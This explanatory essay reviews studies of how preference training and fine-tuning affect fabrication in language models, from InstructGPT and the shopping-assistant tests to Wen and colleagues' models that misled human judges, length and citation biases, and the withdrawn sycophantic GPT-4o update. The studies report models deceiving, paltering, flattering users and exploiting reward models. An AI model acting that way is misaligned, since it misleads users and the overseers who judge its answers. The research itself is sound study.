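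Much of GPT-3's high rate probably reflects a failure to attempt the task. In an example from OpenAI, a user asks GPT-3 to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old, and it replies with a list of similar requests, beginning with one about the theory of gravity. A model that does this when asked for a summary will produce material that isn't in the source.

The rise after SFT is harder to interpret. In a separate test for toxic language, Ouyang and colleagues found that labelers liked the SFT model's outputs least, and suggested that the model might be writing very short or degenerate ones. If its summaries were also short, length alone could explain the rise. In the example above, going from three claims to seven raises the rate from 8% to 17%. Settling this would require a count of hallucinations per claim, but the labelers recorded only one mark per answer.

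Closed-domain tasks (summarisation, extraction and questions about a supplied text) were also rare, together making up less than 9% of the reward model's training prompts. The model therefore had few examples from which to learn that adding information that is not in the source is a fault.

The result was the opposite on TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite popular misconceptions. SFT barely changed the score, and RLHF doubled it. The exception was the smallest InstructGPT model, which did slightly worse than a GPT-3 model of the same size. One round of preference training thus seems to have increased one kind of unfounded statement and reduced another.

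RLHF also made the models more willing to abstain. When the prompt told them to reply "I have no comment" if unsure, the InstructGPT models were more likely than GPT-3 to give up an informative answer rather than state a falsehood. They sometimes hedged too much. When asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, InstructGPT answered that nobody could accurately predict it. Ouyang and colleagues suspected that this hedging came partly from their instructions to labelers to reward epistemic humility. If so, RLHF can encourage confident invention but encouraged caution here because the labelers were looking for it.

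### Truthfulness and calibration on multiple-choice questions

In *More RLHF, More Trust?*, Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju (2024) ran a cleaner version of the three-checkpoint comparison on four small open models: Llama-7B and three Pythia models with 1.4 to 6.9 billion parameters. They used about 100,000 pairs of better and worse replies from a public dataset that Anthropic had collected to train helpful and harmless assistants. They first trained each model to imitate the better replies, then ran PPO and DPO separately from that SFT checkpoint.

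They tested truthfulness by asking the models to pick the one correct answer to each TruthfulQA question from four or five options. Accuracy fell by an average of 25% across all models and both algorithms. The 25% appears to be relative, such as a fall from 40% to 30%, since the same results include a 150% rise in biased answers.

Most of the fall came at the SFT step, so comparing only the first and last checkpoints would have wrongly attributed it to PPO and DPO. SFT trains models to imitate example answers, which can cause fabrication in its own way. Preference data still played a part, because the answers the models imitated were the preferred ones from each pair.

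This is weak evidence about fabrication. The model only has to recognise a true statement among printed options, so it can't invent anything. Guessing would score between 20% and 25%, so small models' scores can't fall much. The result also conflicts with InstructGPT's, where RLHF doubled the TruthfulQA score. The two studies differ in model size, question format and what the labelers were looking for, so they don't show which difference explains the conflict.

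OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) measured calibration instead. On multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a broad test of academic and professional knowledge, it grouped answers by the probability the model had given them and compared each group's average confidence with its accuracy. The expected calibration error is the average gap,

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{k} \frac{n_k}{N}\,\big|\text{accuracy}_k - \text{confidence}_k\big|,$$

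where group $k$ holds $n_k$ of the $N$ answers. It rose from 0.007 for the base model to 0.074 after post-training, the name for all the fine-tuning that follows pretraining. The average gap between confidence and accuracy therefore grew from under one percentage point to more than seven.

The formula for the optimum of the KL-penalised objective suggests how RLHF could do this to a model without changing how often its first choice is right. Take a set of questions on which the reference model gives its first choice a probability of 60% and is right 60% of the time. If the reward model scores that choice one point above the only alternative, and $\beta = 0.5$, the odds rise sevenfold and the probability becomes 92%, but the choice is still right only 60% of the time. The GPT-4 comparison has only two checkpoints, though, so it cannot separate the effect of RLHF from that of SFT.

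Worse calibration does not by itself mean more fabrication. Kalai and colleagues proved a lower bound on a model's errors that falls as calibration error grows, so a badly calibrated model may make more or fewer errors than a base model. In practice, worse calibration makes the model's probabilities a poorer guide to which answers someone should check.

### Rewarding assistants for satisfied shoppers

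The clearest rise in unsupported claims comes from a simulated shopping test in *Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), which compared Llama models of 7 and 8 billion parameters before and after RLHF that rewarded immediate user satisfaction. In each scenario, a shopper wants a product with some feature, such as an 8K display, and asks an assistant for help. The shopper can see only the prices, while the assistant has a table of product features that may be incomplete.

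The researchers then varied the table's information about whether the cheapest product had the feature the shopper wanted, which produced 3,600 scenarios. The following shares of the 8-billion-parameter model's responses stated that the product had the feature.

| What the assistant's table contained | Before RLHF | After RLHF |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The product has the feature | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Nothing about the feature | 20.9% | 84.5% |
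| The product lacks the feature | 11.8% | 67.9% |

The middle row measures unsupported claims almost by definition, because the assistant had no information either way. The share of those cases in which it told the shopper the feature was unknown fell from 62.3% to 9.7%.

Liang and colleagues tested whether RLHF increased false claims by making models more confused about the truth. They used multiple-choice questions to estimate the probability $p$ that a model gave each statement, then compared it with the model's explicit claim $y$ (1 for true, 0 for false). Their "Bullshit Index" is $1 - |r(p,y)|$, where $r$ is the correlation between the two. An index near 0 means the model's claims follow its beliefs, and an index near 1 means they are largely independent of them. The index rose by 0.285 after RLHF. They concluded that the models had become less committed to reporting the truth, but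 not much more confused about it.

Satisfaction also rose, with more than 80% of answers receiving the top rating after RLHF, which Liang and colleagues describe as a 48% increase. Over the same training, unverified claims increased by 55.6%, and paltering, which means misleading someone with statements that are literally true, increased by 57.8%. Paltering also became more harmful to the shopper. Liang and colleagues estimated that the amount by which it reduced the value of the final purchase nearly doubled, while the reduction from an unverified claim hardly changed.

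The increases were much smaller outside the shopping task. On a benchmark of 2,400 scenarios with other kinds of assistant, unverified claims increased by 9.4%, and on political questions by 4.2%. A language model graded the responses. These categories are hard to judge, and human raters agreed with one another only slightly more than chance, although the model matched the majority's verdict in 70% to 90% of cases. The table above is stronger evidence because the true state of each product was known. But the comparison has no separate SFT checkpoint, and the training rewarded immediate satisfaction, which is a narrower target than most chatbot developers set.

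### People accepted more wrong answers, but the models were no better

The shop experiment measured what models claimed. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) also measured whether people believed the models' claims. Their "before" checkpoint was the SFT model, so the comparison isolates the effect of reinforcement learning.

The main task came from QuALITY, a set of questions about passages of roughly 5,000 tokens. The model had to choose between two answers and argue for its choice. The researchers fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on existing answers and arguments (SFT), then trained it using PPO with one of two reward models. The task-specific reward model was trained on people's judgements of such arguments, and the general one on data from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two models.

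For a second task, programming, the researchers had too few human judgements to train a reward model. In a pilot study, people usually checked a program with two or three simple tests, so the researchers set the reward to 1 if the program passed the two easiest tests in the benchmark and 0 otherwise.

Thirty-five experienced readers then judged the answers on QuALITY, with access to the passage and three minutes for each question. Ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to judge each program and could run it. Both groups earned more for correct judgements and didn't know which checkpoint's output they were judging.

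| Reward in training | Change in human approval | Judgements that were wrong | Wrong outputs that people accepted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Task-specific reward model | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| General reward model | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Two easiest tests (programming) | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three. With the task-specific reward, readers did worse than random guessing. Carelessness doesn't seem to explain the change, because readers used the full three minutes with both checkpoints, and the students spent slightly longer on programs from the RLHF model and wrote slightly more tests.

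Some of the persuasion relied on fabricated evidence. One question asked what would follow from redirecting funds to open-access journals. The RLHF model gave the wrong answer and supported it with invented statistics about the economic benefits of open access, presented as quotations. The reader agreed, explaining that the "statement and statistics indicate that the answer is correct". The SFT model also fabricated evidence, but its fabrications were sometimes irrelevant or nonsensical, and readers found them less convincing. Wen and colleagues describe these cases but don't count them, so their study supports the claim that RLHF made fabricated evidence more convincing but doesn't establish whether RLHF made it more frequent.

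As a control, they trained the models again with true correctness as the reward, which meant choosing the right answer on QuALITY or passing every test in programming. Correctness rose this time, and people's acceptance of wrong outputs increased much less. On QuALITY, the arguments became less convincing because they did not affect the reward, and many readers marked themselves as unsure.

### A reward model that never saw the story

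Other researchers later read the released code and found that the QuALITY experiment had withheld the evidence from both the judge and the model. The reward model received the question, the two answers and the argument, but no part of the story, so it could not distinguish real quotations from invented ones and could reward arguments only for sounding plausible. An appendix table in the original paper does omit the story from the reward model's inputs. But it also omits the story from the policy's inputs, even though the policy saw some of it, so a reader could hardly have worked out what happened.

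The policy saw only the first 482 tokens of each story, about a tenth of the average length. When the researchers checked these openings with GPT-4o, it judged that 88.6% of the training examples and 86.4% of the validation examples did not contain enough information to settle the question. After training with the original code, each model chose the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time and argued for it.

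The replication repeated the training with the general reward model and made three changes:

- Both the policy and the reward model received the whole story.
- Llama-3.1-8B replaced Llama-2-7B, which could not fit the longer stories into its context.
- The policy reasoned before answering, and new prompts told both models that word-for-word quotations from the story would carry a "verified" mark and that nobody should trust the others.

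Accuracy rose from 49% before PPO to 72% after it, whereas it had stayed near 50% in the original set-up. Reward and accuracy now increased together, so the reward hacking had disappeared.

The researchers then kept the new model and prompts but gave the policy a shortened story and again hid the story from the reward model. Accuracy stayed close to chance, which shows how much the full story had helped. But they defined reward hacking as accuracy falling while the reward rises, and that didn't happen, so the missing story can't be the whole explanation for the original result. The older model or the older prompts must also have contributed, but they didn't test which. Their definition is also narrow, because it excludes cases where accuracy stays at chance while the reward rises for something other than correct answers.

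Wen and colleagues replied that they had deliberately used a weak judge, withholding the story to simulate real people who don't have time to check every claim against a long article. They said that truncation is common in popular training software, that many companies cannot afford to train on long texts, and that they had never prompted, trained or explicitly rewarded the model to deceive. Their critics answered that the earlier debate experiments behind this design had given judges other help, including a tool that verified quotations, and that the paper had not explained why it left this help out.

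The replication covered only one of the three settings and included no human study, partly because each run needed eight high-end processors for about three days. In the programming task, the researchers found milder truncation, which affected roughly a third of the problem descriptions. They said they would be somewhat surprised if it explained most of the effect there. The rise in accepted wrong programs, from 29.6% to 47.9%, is therefore still evidence, though a reward based on two easy tests is unusually weak.

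For QuALITY, the critics are right that the experiment doesn't show what happens when developers give a model and its judge the material they need. But it may still fairly represent how fabricated citations arise. When someone asks about an obscure subject, the model often lacks the answer, and a labeler who compares two replies without looking up their references is much like a reward model without the story. However, the policy had to choose A or B and defend it, so the experiment could not show whether a model allowed to say "I can't tell from this" would have learned to do so.

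### The effect depends on what the judge checks

These studies don't support a general rule that preference training increases fabrication. Fabrication increased in the shop, where the shopper couldn't check claims, but accuracy rose substantially in the replication that supplied the whole story. That gain may not be due to the judge alone, because the policy also received the story. Wen and colleagues' control is better evidence because it changed only the reward. When correctness determined the reward, the models became more accurate and misled people much less.

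Judges who have the evidence may not use it. InstructGPT's labelers had the source text in the prompt when they ranked summaries, yet closed-domain hallucination still rose when preference training followed SFT. Longer answers may explain the increase, or people ranking up to nine answers for helpfulness may rarely compare each sentence with the source. The same training, however, doubled the TruthfulQA score.

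None of these experiments counted invented references at each checkpoint, so a developer who wants that number has to measure it. The developer would give the SFT and RLHF checkpoints the same requests for sources, including some on obscure topics, then count invented references per answer, the share of all references that are invented, and abstentions. If the model is also trained with correctness rewards, which can separately teach it to guess, the developer needs another checkpoint from just before that stage.

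## Why learned rewards can pay for confident, detailed falsehoods

A labeler comparing two answers can immediately see that one cites a paper and the other contains an admission that the model has none to cite. Checking whether the paper exists takes a search, and checking whether it supports the claim requires reading it. Labelers who lack the time or the sources have to judge an answer by its length, how sure it sounds, whether it agrees with the user, and whether it has references.

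The reward model learns from labelers' choices and receives only the text they saw, so it gives high scores to features the winning answers shared, and the policy learns to produce those features. If a false answer can be as long, confident and well referenced as a true one, nothing in this process separates the two. Researchers have measured how each of these features affects labelers' choices and reward model scores, and they have studied length most thoroughly.

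### Length

In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) traced the preference for long answers through every stage of training, using Llama-7B and three preference datasets. In WebGPT, people chose between long answers to general questions. In the Stack Exchange data, the preferred answer to a technical question was the one with more upvotes. In RLCD, a language model wrote both the better and the worse reply in each conversation.

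| | WebGPT | Stack Exchange | RLCD |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pairs in which the longer answer was preferred | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
| Correlation between length and reward | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Average tokens per answer, before and after PPO | 100 → 230 | 203 → 257 | 59 → 94 |
| Share of the reward gain not due to length | 2% | 53% | 27% |
| Win rate over the SFT model, learned reward | 58% | 58% | 63% |
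| Win rate over the SFT model, length-only reward | 56% | 59% | 64% |

In the WebGPT data, people chose the longer answer only slightly more than half the time. But the reward model trained on their choices gave scores that correlated strongly with length, and the policy trained on those scores more than doubled the length of its answers. Singhal and colleagues compared answers from before and after PPO within the same 20-token length range to measure how much of the gain in reward came from length. On WebGPT, the reward for answers of similar length hardly increased.

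They then threw the learned reward away and trained the policy on length alone. The replacement reward was highest at a target length $L$ and fell on either side of it:

$$R^*(y) = 1 - \left|\frac{\mathrm{len}(y)}{L} - 1\right|.$$

Training with the length-only reward did about as well as training with the learned reward on all three datasets. The judges were language models used in place of people, and they may have favoured long answers. But they can't have responded only to length. On WebGPT, the policy trained with the length-only reward averaged 118 tokens and won 56% of its comparisons, while the longest of eight answers from the SFT model averaged 141 tokens and won only 48%. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the KL penalty discouraged repetitive padding, so the policy had to reach the target length with fuller descriptions.

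They did not check any facts, but if they are right, the reward can encourage fabrication. Training a policy that gains reward by adding detail pushes it to do so even on subjects where it has little information, and the reward is the same whether the detail is true or not.

Singhal and colleagues tracked a reward model's predictions during training, which helps explain why such models pick up length so readily. The model had almost no confidence on most pairs. It was confident mainly on pairs where length predicted the preferred answer, and when it was confidently wrong, it had usually picked the longer answer. Balancing the data so that the longer answer lost as often as it won helped on Stack Exchange, where the policy ended up with shorter answers that the judges liked better. On WebGPT, balancing left the reward model barely more accurate than guessing, and on RLCD, the correlation with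 length hardly fell.

Some newer models no longer favour longer answers. Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026), in *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, tested four open models as judges of answers to scientific questions. On one of their two datasets, three general-purpose models favoured longer answers, while Skywork-Critic, which its developers had trained as a reward model, did not. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, used GPT-4 Turbo to pad answers with redundant phrases. GPT-3.5 Turbo chose the padded answers more often than the originals. Five judges from 2026, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, chose a good answer less often once it was padded, with a median drop of 12 percentage points. Padding adds no information, though, so this doesn't show how these judges would treat extra, invented details.

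### Assertiveness, stated confidence and agreement

A confident tone affects labelers even when they are looking for errors. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) prompted models to write more or less assertively and compared crowdworkers' error reports with more careful annotations. The crowdworkers missed more factual errors in the assertive answers. Telling labelers to put truth first therefore doesn't remove the problem, because tone affects what they believe is true. Hosking and colleagues also found preliminary evidence that training on human feedback makes models more assertive.

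Reward models also respond to confidence. In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) attached explicit confidence scores to answers and found that reward models favoured high stated confidence regardless of answer quality. A policy trained on such a reward loses points for writing "I am not sure this paper exists", even when that is accurate.

The evidence on agreement comes mainly from Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*. In human preference data, they found that people were more likely to prefer an answer that matched the user's views. They also tested the preference model behind Anthropic's Claude 2 on users' misconceptions. It scored a well-written answer that endorsed the misconception above a bare correction 95% of the time. The endorsement usually lost to a correction that explained the mistake helpfully,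 but on the hardest misconceptions it won 45% of the time. A truthful answer's score therefore depends heavily on how well it is written, and a short "I know of no source" resembles the bare correction.

Agreeing with the user can lead a model directly to fabricate citations. A user who asks for "the study that proved" something assumes that one exists. If none does, the model has to contradict that assumption to answer honestly, but it can go along with it by inventing a reference.

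Lambert recounts that OpenAI withdrew its 25 April 2025 update to GPT-4o after three days because the model endorsed almost anything users told it, including one user's belief that they were a god and a prophet. OpenAI had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and this reward for pleasing users outweighed the others. The model did well on the usual benchmarks, and users in live tests preferred it. Some expert testers felt something was off, but none of the tests OpenAI used to decide on the release measured sycophancy.

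### Citations that nobody opens

*Search Arena* (2025), a study of votes on chatbots with web search, classified each citation by whether the source supported the claim attached to it. Supporting citations raised an answer's chance of winning (coefficient 0.29), and irrelevant ones raised it almost as much (0.27). Citations that contradicted the claim had no significant effect. For some of the irrelevant citations, the model had made up a connection between the source and the claim. These votes would give a reward model little signal for distinguishing a source that supports a claim from one that merely shares its topic.

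Researchers judging answers in their own area seem harder to impress with length or citation count. *SciArena* (2025), a platform where scientists compare answers based on the literature, reports that its voters prefer citations that fit the sentence, and that length sways them less than half as much as it sways Search Arena's users. Hou and colleagues reanalysed 12,249 of these votes, estimating each feature's effect with the others held fixed. An answer with one standard deviation more citations was 3.5 percentage points less likely to win, while one that drew on a wider range of sources was 1.8 points more likely to win. In a second dataset of 169 comparisons by PhD-level annotators, an answer was 10 points less likely to win when its in-text citations and reference list did not match.

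The annotators in both datasets had access to the cited sources, which may explain the difference. But they were also experts, and the results are correlations. Expertise alone may not stop annotators from favoring answers with more citations. In the literature-review tasks on *OmniScientist* (2025), a platform for human and AI researchers, such answers consistently scored higher, even when they discussed each work only briefly, and in one case the number of citations nearly decided the vote.

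Many developers now use language models instead of people to compare answers, so these AI judges' reactions matter as much as people's. In the most direct test of those reactions, Lukassen and colleagues took 150 questions, each with a better and a worse answer, and had GPT-4 Turbo invent a book, a web address and a quotation as sources for the answers. They then added each fake source to one answer of the pair and recorded how the judges' verdicts changed.

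| Judge | Change in votes when the worse answer has the citation | Change when the better answer has it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | +12 points | +6 points |
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | −13 points | −14 points |
| Median of five 2026 judges | −22 points | −36 points |

The oldest judge favored answers with invented citations, while the newer ones penalized them. When the invented citation was on the better answer, the 2026 judges' accuracy fell from 67% to 31%. This suggests that AI judges don't always favor answers with references, but the result has two limits. Some of the invented citations were absurd, such as a Nelson Mandela quotation supporting the answer that a bird leaves its nest. Lukassen and colleagues also added no real citations for comparison, so the judges may have penalized unnecessary references in general. If so, training a model with such a judge would discourage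 real citations as well as fabricated ones.

Hou and colleagues' experiments suggest that AI judges penalise references that look wrong. They altered the reference list of one answer in each pair and left its text alone. Shuffling the words of the titles or changing the publication years reduced all four judges' preference for that answer by 6 to 20 percentage points. Swapping the web addresses between references, so that each title pointed to the wrong page, reduced it by only 2 to 4 points. Someone opening the links would have found the swapped addresses immediately, but the judges couldn't open them. The judges also lacked the experts' strong preference against mismatched citations. A well-formed invented reference has none of the visible errors that lowered these judges' ratings.

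Judges' written explanations are a poor guide to what influenced their scores. *The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026) labelled answers as written by an expert, an ordinary person, a language model or an unknown author. AI judges favoured the answers in that order and almost never mentioned the label in their explanations. To find out whether a judge rewards citations, a developer has to add and remove them and compare the scores. Comparing only the verdicts can miss an effect. Lukassen and colleagues also tested models that return a probability for each answer, and on about a fifth of the prompts an added citation moved that probability by more than ten points without changing the winner. If the probability serves as a reward, the shift still changes what the policy learns.

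None of these studies tested a conventional reward model, which gives each answer a single score, on real and invented references for the same claim. A developer should run that test before training, because training can amplify even a modest preference for invented references.

### How a 70% preference becomes an 88% fabrication rate

Suppose raters who cannot check references compare an answer containing an invented citation with "I know of no source", and prefer the invention 70% of the time. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a reward model that fits their choices gives the invention a lead of

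$$r_{\text{invented}} - r_{\text{honest}} = \ln\frac{0.7}{0.3} \approx 0.85.$$

At the optimum of the KL-penalised objective, training therefore multiplies the odds of inventing by $e^{0.85/\beta}$. More generally, if a share $p$ of raters prefers the invention,

$$\text{odds after} = \text{odds before} \times \left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{1/\beta}.$$

With $\beta = 0.2$, the multiplier is $(7/3)^5$, or about 69. If the reference model invents a citation 10% of the time and otherwise admits that it has none, the odds of an invented citation are 1 to 9. Multiplying by 69 raises them to about 7.7 to 1, or a rate of 88%. If the raters instead check and prefer the honest answer 70% of the time, the original odds are divided by 69, and the rate drops from 10% to 0.16%.

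The table gives the fabrication rate after training for other values, always starting from 10%.

| Raters who prefer the invention | $\beta = 1$ | $\beta = 0.5$ | $\beta = 0.2$ | $\beta = 0.1$ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 70% | 21% | 38% | 88% | 99.8% |
| 55% | 12% | 14% | 23% | 45% |
| 50% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 30% | 4.5% | 2.0% | 0.16% | 0.002% |

Whether the fabrication rate rises or falls depends only on whether $p$ is above or below one half. The strength of the KL penalty, $\beta$, determines how far it moves. A larger penalty limits the increase caused by a bad reward, but the rate never falls below the 10% it started from. With a good reward, the same penalty preserves some of the reference model's fabrications. At $\beta = 1$, raters who favour honesty only bring the rate down to 4.5%.

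Real runs stop well short of this optimum. Singhal and colleagues used a KL coefficient of 0.04, at which a reward gap of 0.85 would multiply the odds by more than a billion. The calculation indicates the direction of the change and how strongly small preferences can compound, but it doesn't reliably predict a rate.

It also assumes that the reward model can tell invented citations from real ones. When it can't, careful raters may not be enough. Say that four fifths of the cited answers in the comparisons have real references and one fifth have invented ones. The raters check every reference, and they prefer an answer with real references to the admission 95% of the time and one with invented references only 5% of the time. A reward model that can't tell the two kinds apart learns the average, a 77% preference for any answer with a reference. The reward gap is then about 1.2, larger than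 the gap produced by the raters who checked nothing.

Reward models can detect some fabricated citations because their pretraining covers many famous works, and they may also learn that references on some obscure topics are usually bad. But the text alone gives little evidence of whether a plausible title in a small field is real. A fix has to base the reward on a check of the reference, either by showing the reward model the evidence or by having a program look the reference up.

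### What happens when training pushes harder

The reward model's scores also contain errors unrelated to what raters want, which the odds calculation ignores, and training leads the policy to exploit those errors too. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured the effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Having people judge the policy throughout training would have cost too much, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. They used its choices to train smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, then optimised policies against a proxy and scored the results with both the proxy and the gold model.

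The proxy's score kept rising, while the gold score rose at first, levelled off and then fell. This is reward over-optimisation. It differs from ordinary overfitting, as Lambert points out, because the policy really does get better at what the proxy measures, including on new prompts. Gao and colleagues fitted the gold score as a function of the distance $d = \sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}}$ between the policy and its starting point:

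$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(a - b\log d).$$

The first formula describes best-of-$n$ sampling, which draws several answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. The second describes reinforcement learning. The constants $a$ and $b$ depend on the size of the proxy, and larger proxies give a later and gentler decline. The second formula peaks where its derivative is zero, at $d = e^{a/b - 1}$. The gain falls back to zero at $d = e^{a/b}$, about 2.7 times the value of $d$ at the peak.

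A KL penalty limits $d$, so it can stop the policy before the gold score falls. But in Gao and colleagues' experiments, policies trained with a penalty had no better gold scores at any given distance than policies trained without one, so the penalty worked much like ending training early. Singhal and colleagues saw something similar with length. Tripling their KL coefficient cut the average WebGPT answer from 230 tokens to 120, but answers on all three datasets were still longer than the SFT model's, and on RLCD they were slightly longer than with the smaller penalty. The judges also preferred the answers from standard PPO, so the larger penalty had held back useful changes too.

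Developers sometimes check for over-optimisation by scoring the policy with a second reward model that isn't used to train it. In an experiment that Lambert describes, Anthropic split its preference data in half, trained a reward model on each half and optimised the policy against only one of the two models. When their scores diverge, the policy has begun to exploit errors specific to the model it is optimised against.

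Neither this check nor Gao and colleagues' curve will reveal fabrications that raters like. The gold model represents the raters' preferences, including their mistakes, and both of Anthropic's reward models were trained on judgments from the same kind of rater. If raters favour convincing inventions, all these scores rise as the policy invents more, from the first step of training. The fabrication rate can therefore rise while the run looks healthy by these measures, much as sycophancy did in the GPT-4o update. Detecting the rise would require counting fabrications directly at each checkpoint.

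### Could a model fabricate even when truth pays better?

In the cases discussed so far, fabrication increases only where the reward favours it. Xu, Qu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Epistemic Traps* that a language model can settle into fabrication even when truthful answers earn more. In their formal model, the reward model approves a fluent falsehood with probability $p_F$ and a truthful answer with probability $p_T$. The language model estimates these probabilities using a single parameter, $\theta$, with $\theta$ as the chance of approval for the falsehood and $1-\theta$ as the chance for the truth, so it can't represent a case in which both are usually approved.

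If the model answers falsely a share $\pi$ of the time, the belief that best fits its experience is

$$\theta^* = \pi\, p_F + (1-\pi)(1-p_T),$$

and it chooses the falsehood whenever $\theta^*$ is above one half. Take $p_T = 0.9$ and $p_F = 0.6$. A model that already fabricates 85% of the time arrives at $\theta^* = 0.525$ and carries on, because it mostly sees falsehoods being approved and concludes that truth would fail. A model that fabricates less than 80% of the time moves to truth. Truth is the only stable outcome when $p_T > 0.5 > p_F$, a much stricter condition than $p_T > p_F$.

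The trap depends entirely on the one-parameter belief, and there is little reason to think that RLHF creates such a belief. PPO and GRPO compare each sampled answer's reward with the policy's usual reward. As long as the policy sometimes answers truthfully and truthful answers get a higher reward on average, these updates favour truthful answers. The trap also disappears if raters compare the two answers directly. One must then win, so $p_F + p_T = 1$, the formula reduces to $\theta^* = p_F$, and the model picks whichever answer wins more often.

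The experiments by Xu and colleagues don't close this gap, because they tested agreement with false beliefs, such as a flat earth, rather than fabrication, and involved no training. Six language models each chose between honesty and agreement for 50 rounds, with their ten most recent choices and scores in the prompt. The models were reliably honest when honesty usually scored and agreement usually didn't, and they switched back and forth when both usually failed, as the theory predicts. But a model that simply repeats whatever just scored and changes after a failure would also keep switching in that case.

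## Training on facts the model does not know

A model can learn to fabricate before any reward is used. During SFT it imitates example answers written by people or larger models, which may have drawn on a web search or on knowledge that the model in training lacks. Suppose one example cites Adam Kalai's real 2001 dissertation by title. If the model saw that title often enough in pretraining, it learns to recall it when asked. Otherwise it has nothing to recall, and the example mostly teaches it to answer a request for a source with something that looks like a title, a university and a year.

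According to The Decoder, OpenAI co-founder John Schulman argued in a 2023 talk at Berkeley that pretraining leaves the network with something like a graph of facts, and that fine-tuning teaches it a function that reads answers off the graph. If the graph contains the genre of Star Wars, training on the answer "Sci-Fi" teaches the model to answer from the graph. But if the graph lacks the name of the Han Solo spin-off, training on the correct answer, "Solo", teaches the model to answer even when it lacks the fact. Conversely, training on "I don't know" when the graph contains the answer teaches the model to withhold facts it has.

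The people writing the examples can't easily avoid either error, because they don't know what the model knows. Gao had already pointed out in *Behavior Cloning Is Miscalibrated* (2021) that a human demonstrator may know more than the model that imitates them. Schulman expected small models trained on ChatGPT's answers to have the same problem.

Reinforcement learning could fix this because it scores answers that the model generates itself. If the reward depends on accuracy, a model that knows the fact gains by answering, while one that would have to guess usually loses. The same reward can therefore teach one model to answer a question and another to decline, which a fixed example answer cannot do. Schulman thought that language models can already estimate whether they know the answer to a simple question. He argued that SFT can teach them to express doubt and that reinforcement learning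 can teach them when to do so. One obstacle he saw is that reward models trained on rankings don't measure how much worse a wrong answer is.

### Learning new facts damages old ones

Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, tested the first half of the argument in a controlled experiment with Google's PaLM 2. They began by asking the base model short factual questions, such as "Where is Paris located?", to find out which answers it knew. They asked each question with ten different prompts, each containing four worked examples. For each prompt they took the model's most likely answer and 16 random samples, which gave 170 answers per question.

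| Category | What the base model did | Share of questions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| HighlyKnown | Most likely answer right with every prompt | 24% |
| MaybeKnown | Most likely answer right with some prompts | 23% |
| WeaklyKnown | Most likely answer never right, but some random samples were | 17% |
| Unknown | No answer right | 36% |

They then fine-tuned the model on sets of equal size with different shares of Unknown examples. The model learned the Unknown examples much more slowly than the known ones. Accuracy on separate development questions peaked after five to ten passes through the data, when the model had learned most of the known examples but few of the Unknown ones. At that point, removing the Unknown examples from the training set made almost no difference to accuracy. They lowered accuracy later, as the model memorised them.

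The effect is clearest in models trained on a single category. The table gives their accuracy, in percent, at the best checkpoint and after 50 passes.

| Trained only on | HighlyKnown test questions | All test questions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| HighlyKnown | 98.7 → 98.4 | 40.5 → 40.0 |
| MaybeKnown | 98.4 → 97.5 | 43.6 → 43.2 |
| WeaklyKnown | 95.0 → 73.5 | 39.2 → 35.4 |
| Unknown | 95.6 → 55.8 | 37.5 → 25.8 |

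The model that memorised Unknown facts got 44% of the HighlyKnown questions wrong, although the base model had answered them correctly with every prompt. Training on MaybeKnown facts gave the best overall accuracy, so keeping only HighlyKnown facts removes useful training examples.

Across all the mixtures, a linear formula fitted test accuracy well ($R^2 = 0.86$):

$$\text{accuracy} \approx 36.9 + 7.3\,\frac{N_{\text{known}}}{|D|} - 8.3\,\frac{N_{\text{unknown}}}{|D|},$$

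where the $N$s count the examples the model has learned so far and $|D|$ is the size of the training set. Learning a full set of known facts adds about seven points, and learning a full set of unknown ones costs about eight. Accuracy also fell on kinds of question that were absent from training, so memorising unknown locations could make the model worse at naming founders. Gekhman and colleagues took this as a sign that the model had picked up a general habit of giving ungrounded answers.

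*Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues, 2026) reproduced the result on Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1. In the smallest model, accuracy on held-out known facts peaked at 93% and then fell by about 15 points as training on unknown facts continued. Accuracy stayed stable when the training data left out the unknown facts.

Their evidence, however, favours a different explanation. They taught models invented places, each paired with a real country. Some had names spliced from real cities, such as "Bergadena", and others had random codes, such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". If the harm came simply from practice in asserting unknown facts, both kinds should have caused it. After a million new facts, the city-like names had cost 39 points of accuracy on known places, while the codes had cost between zero and four. Names that were partly code fell in between. Kaplan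 and colleagues conclude that new facts overwrite old ones stored under similar internal representations, so that learning about Bergadena corrupts what the model knows about Milan. (A model might also learn to guess only about things that look like codes, which this test would not detect.)

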